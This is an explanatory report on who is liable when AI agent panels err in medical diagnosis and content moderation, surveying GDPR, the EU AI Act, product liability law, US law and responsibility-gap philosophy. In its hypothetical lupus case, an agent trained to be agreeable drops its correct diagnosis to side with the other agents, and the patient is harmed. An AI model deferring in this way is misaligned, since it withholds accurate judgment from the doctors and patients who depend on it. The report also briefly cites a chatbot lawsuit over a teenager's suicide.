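The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to both fields. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

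The rule is stricter for health data. A decision based solely on automated processing of such data needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A clinic that let a panel send patients home by itself would therefore need one of these, and a statement in its privacy notice would not be enough.

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers a content moderation decision depends largely on how the decision affects the user. Losing one comment is unlikely to be significant enough, but losing an account that someone needs for work may be. In 2024, an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to X, formerly Twitter, after its software restricted the visibility of an account whose owner used it professionally.

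European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having a person routinely approve whatever the software recommends. The person must have real influence over the decision, with the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA would not reveal in detail how it had calculated the score. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. Under that reading, the law would have had a gap, because the lender didn't know how the score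 worked, and the agency that did know would have had no duty to explain it.

A similar argument could apply to a company that runs a diagnostic panel for hospitals. If staff nearly always follow the panel's recommendations to send patients home, a court could find that the company made those decisions. The company would then need a legal basis under Article 22 and would owe the patients an explanation. This would extend the ruling, which concerned credit and contracts. A doctor who examines the patient before agreeing also differs from a lender who reads a credit score. The argument is strongest where the reviewer sees only the panel's output.

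In a 2025 case about another credit company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people are entitled to a concise and intelligible account of how a system used their data to reach its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Giving a patient only a 4,500-word transcript of the agents' debate would fall short for much the same reason.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that review is a token gesture, because a perfect reviewer would approve 95 per cent of the answers from a panel that is right 95 per cent of the time. But the rate can show that review is failing if it is higher than the panel's accuracy. If a panel is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases and its reviewer overrules it in 5, the reviewer has missed at least 95 errors. An organisation with a high approval rate would do better to show what its reviewers read, how long they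 had, and how they performed on test cases with known errors.

If a reviewer approves everything the panel recommends, the consequences differ from law to law. Under the GDPR, the decisions may count as fully automated, so the organisation needs one of the exceptions. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform is probably breaking the rule on complaints if its staff only confirm the panel's view of each one. Under the AI Act, a hospital could be in breach from 2028 if it hasn't given its reviewer the training, authority or support to reject the panel's recommendations. The FDA's test depends on what the maker intends the software to do, so one careless doctor doesn't turn an exempt panel into a medical device. But if the maker advertises the panel as a way for doctors to avoid reading patients' notes, the FDA could treat that as evidence that the maker intended doctors to rely on the panel.

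The table covers the main duties under EU law and any US federal equivalents. None of these laws settles who pays when a patient or user is harmed, which is a matter of liability.

| Duty | Medicine | Moderation | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet device rules before sale | EU: now. US: now, unless the software meets all four conditions | None | Supplier |
| Support staff's understanding of AI | EU: now | EU: now | Supplier, hospital and platform |
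| Record and keep logs | EU: from August 2028; from December 2027 for triage | None under the AI Act | Supplier builds the logging; hospital keeps the logs |
| Provide human oversight | EU: from August 2028; from December 2027 for triage | EU: now, for complaints | Supplier designs for it; hospital or platform assigns people |
| Tell people that AI was involved | EU: now, if the system talks to patients; from December 2027 for triage | EU: now, in the statement of reasons | Supplier for systems that talk to patients; hospital for triage; platform |
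| Explain the decision | EU: now, if Article 22 of the GDPR applies | EU: now, for nearly every restriction | Hospital or platform; possibly the supplier after SCHUFA |
| Publish error rates | None under the laws described here | EU: now, once or twice a year | Platform, unless it is small |
| Let people contest the result before a person | EU: now, if the GDPR's contract or consent exception applies | EU: now | Hospital; platform, unless it is small |

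## Who is answerable for a panel's decision?

An AI panel has no money or career to lose, so a person or an organisation has to answer for its mistakes. At present, an injured patient's main claim is usually against the doctor or the hospital. From 9 December 2026, EU rules on defective products will explicitly cover software, so its makers may have to pay for injuries even if they took reasonable care. If a platform wrongly removes a user's post, the user has weaker claims and will often get only the post back.

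### One missed diagnosis

Michigan Public describes a patient in Boston who had a blood clot in the lungs, improved, and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. OpenAI's o1, which was given the records in the Harvard and Beth Israel study, correctly suggested that the symptoms were explained by the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart.

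In a hypothetical hospital case, a panel makes the opposite mistake. One agent suggests lupus but gives way when the others blame the medication. The panel recommends a different drug, a doctor approves, and the patient suffers permanent heart damage.

Four parties contributed to this. The maker of the base model trained it to be agreeable. The company that built the orchestrator ran every agent on that model and left the early suggestion of lupus out of the summary. The hospital never tested the panel on its own patients and gave the doctor 100 cases to approve in a morning. The doctor read the summary but not the notes.

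All four helped cause the harm, but each is to blame only if they were also at fault, for example by ignoring a danger they should have known about. The law sometimes requires a company to pay compensation for a loss even when the company did nothing wrong. The patient may also want an explanation of what someone did and why, even from people who owe no money.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people can have a duty to explain a harm even when they are not to blame for it. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but he would wrong the parents again if he told them that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against owes the victim an answer, even if it is only that they did their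 best and failed. By that test, all four parties owe the patient an answer.

| | To blame if | May owe compensation if | Should explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the base model | It hid or ignored a known weakness | The model was defective (EU) | How it tested the model and what it told buyers |
| Builder of the orchestrator | It knew that agents give way and hid the dissent anyway | The panel was defective (EU) | Why the summary left out lupus |
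| Hospital | It knew, or should have known, that the caseload was unsafe | It or its staff were negligent | Why it chose the panel and how it staffed the reviews |
| Doctor | She had a realistic chance to catch the error | She was negligent, though an employer or insurer usually pays | What she read and why she agreed |

### One wrongful removal

Suppose a woman who sells clothes through a social media account posts the meme that threatens trans women, with a caption condemning it. The platform's panel wrongly labels the post as hate speech. A reviewer employed by an outside contractor approves the decision after 21 seconds, and the platform closes her account. She wins her appeal three weeks later, but by then she has lost £3,000 in sales.

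The platform wrote the rule, chose the panel and agreed on the contractor's targets. The contractor trained the reviewer and enforced those targets. The reviewer made the final mistake, but probably deserves the least blame, because 21 seconds is too little time to weigh a caption against a picture. The contractor may share the blame if it knew that its staff couldn't do the job properly at that speed and said nothing.

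Responsibility is easier to assign in content moderation than in the hospital. A large platform often builds its own moderation system, so the same company designs and uses the panel. The seller has an agreement with the platform, but usually not with the contractor or the reviewer. The platform can restore her account, pay her and explain what happened, while the reviewer may not be allowed to speak to her.

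### Many hands

Responsibility was hard to assign in large organisations such as hospitals and platforms long before they used AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that individuals still escape blame too easily. He holds people responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. One common excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excused one person, it would excuse each of the others in turn, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is often a poor excuse too. The hospital's managers could not have known that this patient's lupus would go unnoticed, but they should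 have known that hurried reviewers miss things.

Thompson accepts that the harm can still be greater than all the individual faults together. He therefore proposes appointing people in advance to look for faults in how an organisation works and to fix them or recommend changes. These people need to be independent and to know the organisation well, but these aims conflict because people often learn how a place really works from friends inside it. In the hospital, such a person might have the power to cut the doctor's caseload or switch off the panel, and would be to blame if they knew about the danger and did nothing.

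Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short when people act together. The missed lupus diagnosis supports them to some extent, because once the facts are known, it isn't hard to say what each of the four did wrong. But it is difficult for the patient to find out those facts, which are in the records of three organisations.

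### Can there be nobody to blame?

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. He starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act on them. Makers and operators can't predict or control what a learning machine will do. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work, so these harms will occur.

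One of his examples is software that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no senior pathologist. An expert could check each result and take responsibility for it, but the software exists because those places have no expert.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that people can be responsible for harm they could not control when it happened. For example, a driver who knows she has epilepsy is responsible if she has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist, because she knowingly took the risk. In the same way, people who choose to use an AI system are responsible for the kinds of accident they should have expected from it. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, there may still be nobody responsible for it.

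That reply to Matthias works well for panels. A hospital can't know which patients its panel will fail, but every published test shows that it will fail some. Matthias says that such statistics don't settle who is responsible, because they can't rule out an error in a particular case. But people are routinely responsible for risks they know only as statistics, such as the risk of driving with epilepsy.

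The comparison with the driver is imperfect, because the driver puts other people in danger, whereas a hospital that uses a panel can make its patients safer. Suppose doctors working alone miss 20 dangerous illnesses in every 1,000, and doctors using a well-tested panel miss 12. The hospital is right to use the panel, even though it knows its doctors will still miss 12. If the panel fails a patient despite good staffing and careful checks, there may be nobody to blame.

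This happens in ordinary medicine too, when a patient dies despite a surgeon's care. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates a special responsibility gap, and in that sense it is right about well-run panels. A patient harmed in this way can still be owed an explanation, and a society can decide to compensate them.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that gaps in responsibility are sometimes welcome. If two patients need the last intensive care bed, a doctor who chooses between them may carry the guilt for years, and letting a machine choose could spare her that. But the hospital would still have decided what the machine should favour, and the family of the patient who didn't get the bed could fairly ask the hospital why. A missed diagnosis isn't a tragic choice, because making the correct diagnosis would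 not have required harming another patient.

### The nearest person takes the blame

People may also blame someone who hardly deserves it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and misleading readings led the operators to conclude that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and the designers had built a control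 room that hid what was happening.

The doctor who approved the panel's answer is in a similar position, because the summary left out the one suggestion that might have made her look again. Elish doesn't say operators are always innocent, and those at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse. She also mentions the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Police had found that she was streaming a television show on her phone, so she was at fault. But Uber had given her the dull job of watching a car drive itself, and lapses of attention are predictable in that job.

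A few famous accidents can't show how often the person closest to an accident takes the blame unfairly. A hospital could investigate its own case by giving 20 other doctors the same summary and the same 100 cases to review in one morning. If 18 of them approved the wrong diagnosis, punishing the doctor who happened to be on duty would do little to protect future patients.

### Is a panel different from a single model?

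The agents in a panel can't answer for its decision. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that it makes no sense to punish something that the punishment can't affect. If five agents run on one model, they are one company's product under five sets of instructions. Blaming the "radiologist" agent for a missed diagnosis hides the role of the people who wrote its instructions and chose the model.

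Using models from several companies adds parties who could be answerable for the panel's decision, but it also gives them a new excuse. Suppose three companies' models vote and all three miss a patient's lupus. As with any unanimous mistake, correcting one vote would not change the outcome, so each company can say its model made no difference.

Kiener discusses a similar puzzle about two assassins who each fire a bullet that would have killed the victim on its own. He argues that both are fully responsible, because a person's responsibility doesn't shrink as more people take part. The comparison isn't exact, since a single vote can't decide the panel's answer. But if one of the three models had been right, the mistake would have required both of the other votes. Thompson uses a similar test to stop people from using one another's involvement as an excuse, and by that test all three models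 contributed.

A panel also leaves a record of its disagreements, which can change who gets the blame. If five agents each list three possible diseases, the record may name up to 15, and after a mistake the right one will often be among them. A lawyer can then say that the hospital's own system had found the disease. That is a fair criticism of the company that left the disease out of the summary, but not of a doctor who never saw it listed.

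### Suing the doctor or the hospital

In *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, Angelo (2026) reports that Adam Rodman, one of the researchers behind the Harvard and Beth Israel study, says there is no formal framework for accountability when AI makes a diagnosis. Few rules deal specifically with this accountability, but the general law of negligence still applies. A patient normally has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent doctor, and injured them as a result.

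In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen examined when a doctor who gets advice from AI could be liable. She mainly risks liability if she departs from standard care and the patient is harmed, whatever the AI recommended. If a panel suggests an unusual treatment, her safest course legally is therefore to ignore the suggestion, even when the panel is right. This could change if most hospitals come to use well-tested panels, because a court may then decide that a competent doctor would have consulted one.

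Experiments with mock jurors suggest that following AI advice can protect a doctor from blame. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults accounts of a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection.

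Doctors who reject correct advice from an AI system can face a greater risk of losing a lawsuit. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. About 73 per cent sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the bleed, compared with 50 per cent if the AI had missed it too. Fear of being sued could therefore push doctors towards agreeing with a panel, and they may already be easy to persuade. Angelo reports on a study from December 2025 in which 67 per cent of the doctors who had first advised against treatment changed their minds after AI advised it.

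A patient can prove that a doctor was careless and still lose the case. In an English case that ended in 2005, a doctor mistook a cancerous lump for a harmless one, and the delay cut the patient's chance of a cure from 42 to 25 per cent. The House of Lords rejected the patient's claim because even a prompt diagnosis probably wouldn't have cured him. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance. Where the English rule applies, a panel could miss many hard-to-treat cancers without anyone owing those patients money.

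Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and a patient can also sue a hospital for its own failings, such as unsafe staffing. In the United States, many hospital doctors aren't employed by the hospital, which makes the first kind of claim harder. Unsafe staffing is the stronger claim in the lupus case, because the hospital set a pace at which no doctor could have checked the panel properly.

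### Suing the makers in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. It covers software, including cloud software, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products that go on sale or into use after 8 December 2026.

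A panel already on sale stays under the old rules from 1985, but a software update could soon bring it under the new ones. If the update changes the panel substantially, the panel counts as a new product from the day of the change. Replacing the base model could count as a substantial change if it raises the risk to patients in a way the maker hadn't planned for.

The directive deals with several of the excuses in the lupus case:

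- The builder of the orchestrator is liable for a defective model that it put into its panel, and the patient can also claim the full amount from the model's maker.
- The model's maker can escape if it proves that the panel's design, or the builder's instructions, caused the defect.
- The doctor's careless approval doesn't reduce what the makers owe the patient.
- A hospital that builds a panel for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

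The rule on careless approval is the best legal protection so far against doctors taking the blame for a panel's errors, although makers may still try to recover some of the compensation from the hospital. The European Union states in the directive's preamble that a warning can't make a defective product safe. A label telling doctors to check every answer would therefore not make a defective panel safe, particularly since makers must allow for foreseeable lapses of concentration.

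The patient still has to prove that the panel was defective, which means less safe than people are entitled to expect. A wrong diagnosis doesn't prove that. If a panel misses 12 dangerous illnesses in 1,000 and good doctors miss 20, a court may well find that the panel was as safe as people are entitled to expect, in which case the 12 patients would get nothing from its maker. The lupus patient has a better case, because a summary that hides dissent is a design flaw.

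The directive makes proof easier in other ways. A court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It must also presume a defect if the panel broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. A missing log can count as such a breach. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect was likely, and needn't explain how the AI works. But patients have three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who was liable, while the AI Act will generally require hospitals to keep logs for only six months.

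All this depends on national laws, because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country writes it into its own law. According to Baird (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by September 2026, and twelve other countries had drafts. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that Austria's government published its draft in October but had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) finds that the drafts differ on compensation for losses such as pain, on disclosure, and on the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

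The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing over someone's fault by letting courts presume, in some cases, that the fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after governments and parliament failed to agree. A patient who blames the hospital's staffing must therefore rely on national negligence law, without that presumption.

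### Suing the makers in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims over her teenage son's suicide against Character.AI, a chatbot company, and against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided whether a company that supplies the underlying technology, such as the maker of a panel's base model, is liable for what another firm builds with it.

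Makers of medical products have two further defences. They can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Federal law blocks many claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest form of review, but generally not claims over devices that went through the quicker route most software takes.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. In effect, this rules out Matthias's argument as a defence, though defendants can still argue that they weren't careless or that someone else was at fault. Texas has allowed doctors to use AI for diagnosis since September 2025 if they review the records it produces and tell the patient. This makes the doctor's duty clear but doesn't ensure she has time to carry it out.

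### What users can get from a platform

In the United States, the seller who lost £3,000 would probably get none of it back. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects platforms from most claims over what their users post and over decisions to remove posts. The First Amendment and the platforms' own terms of service also protect them. Section 230 doesn't cover what a platform writes itself, so the seller could sue for defamation if the platform publicly labelled her a supporter of violence in words its panel had written.

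The EU's product rules won't help her either, because they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not lost sales alone. The Digital Services Act gives users a right to seek compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach of its duties. She would have to show a breach, such as that no person took part in deciding her complaint. A wrong decision reached by the proper procedure may not be enough.

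A person threatened in a post that the panel wrongly cleared may also struggle to hold the platform liable. In the US, Section 230 usually blocks the claim. In the EU, a platform is generally protected until it knows about illegal content, after which it must act quickly. It is unclear whether a platform gains that knowledge when its panel reviews a threat and clears it. A user's report does provide that knowledge if the illegality is obvious, so the victim is in a stronger position after reporting the post.

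Outside appeal bodies offer a cheaper way to challenge a decision than a court. Meta set up the Oversight Board and must carry out its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but the Board chooses only a tiny share of the cases people send it. The certified bodies in the EU take many more cases. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, reported in 2025 that more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions went against the platform. That share isn't an error rate for moderation, because only people with a grievance apply, and it includes cases the platform lost because it didn't supply the post. The platform normally pays the fee, but it doesn't have to follow the ruling, and these bodies don't award lost earnings.

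### Who should answer?

A good rule would make the party that could have prevented the harm answer for it, and would ensure that the injured person gets redress. The main proposals achieve these two aims to different degrees.

| Who answers | Could they have prevented the harm? | Does the injured person get redress? |
|---|---|---|
| A named person for each decision | Only with enough time, information and authority | An explanation, but little money unless an employer or insurer pays |
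| The hospital or platform that uses the panel | Often, since it chose the panel and set the workload | Yes, if the rule doesn't depend on proving fault |
| The developer | Yes for faults in the panel, no for poor staffing | Yes, once someone proves a defect |
| A no-fault fund | No, but its charges can reward safer panels | Yes, usually faster than in court, but perhaps without an explanation |

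The most common proposal in medicine is to name a person who is answerable for each decision. Dinc and Ardic want agents to do preparatory work while clinicians keep responsibility and approve any high-impact decision. This works if the clinician can really refuse. A doctor with 100 cases to approve in a morning can't, and naming her would only decide in advance who takes the blame. It would be better to name the manager who sets the caseload, as Thompson's approach suggests, along with someone whose job is to explain mistakes to patients.

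Making developers liable puts pressure on the people who can fix the panel itself, and the EU's new rules do this fairly well. But a developer can't stop a hospital from cutting its reviewers' time in half after the sale. Patients would also have to prove a defect in a technical dispute with a company that may have far more money than they do.

No-fault schemes avoid much of that dispute. New Zealand's public accident scheme compensates people for injuries caused by medical treatment, including some missed diagnoses, and in return bars most lawsuits for damages. Sweden requires care providers to hold insurance that pays for avoidable injuries. The EU directive lets countries set up funds, preferably without public money, for people who get nothing because the liable company is bankrupt or nobody is liable.

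A compensation fund for panels could be affordable. Suppose hospitals use panels on a million patients a year, one case in 10,000 ends in a serious injury, and each injury costs £200,000. The fund would need £20 million a year, or £20 per patient. If the charge were the same for every panel, a developer would gain nothing from making its panel safer. If the charge depended on each panel's record, the charge for a panel with half the average injury rate would be £10 per patient. The fund should also have to find out what went wrong and tell the patient, because patients need an explanation as well as money.

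The hospital is the best party to compensate the patient first, because the patient knows which hospital treated them, and the hospital has insurance and controls the staffing. It can then recover the money from the developer if the panel was defective. Small clinics can't inspect a language model, but they can refuse to buy a panel from a company that won't share its test results or cover their losses. Of these proposals, only a no-fault fund is designed to compensate patients without a finding of fault or a defect, which matters when a good panel fails a patient and nobody is at fault.

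The platform should answer for moderation decisions, since it writes the rules, chooses the panel and sets the pace of review. It could pay a fixed sum for each successful complaint, plus any proven losses, such as the seller's £3,000. At £20 each, 5,000 successful complaints a day would cost £36.5 million a year, a small amount for the largest platforms. But a platform that paid only for wrongful removals would save money by leaving more threats up. It would also have to pay the victims of threats it wrongly left up, though they are harder to find.
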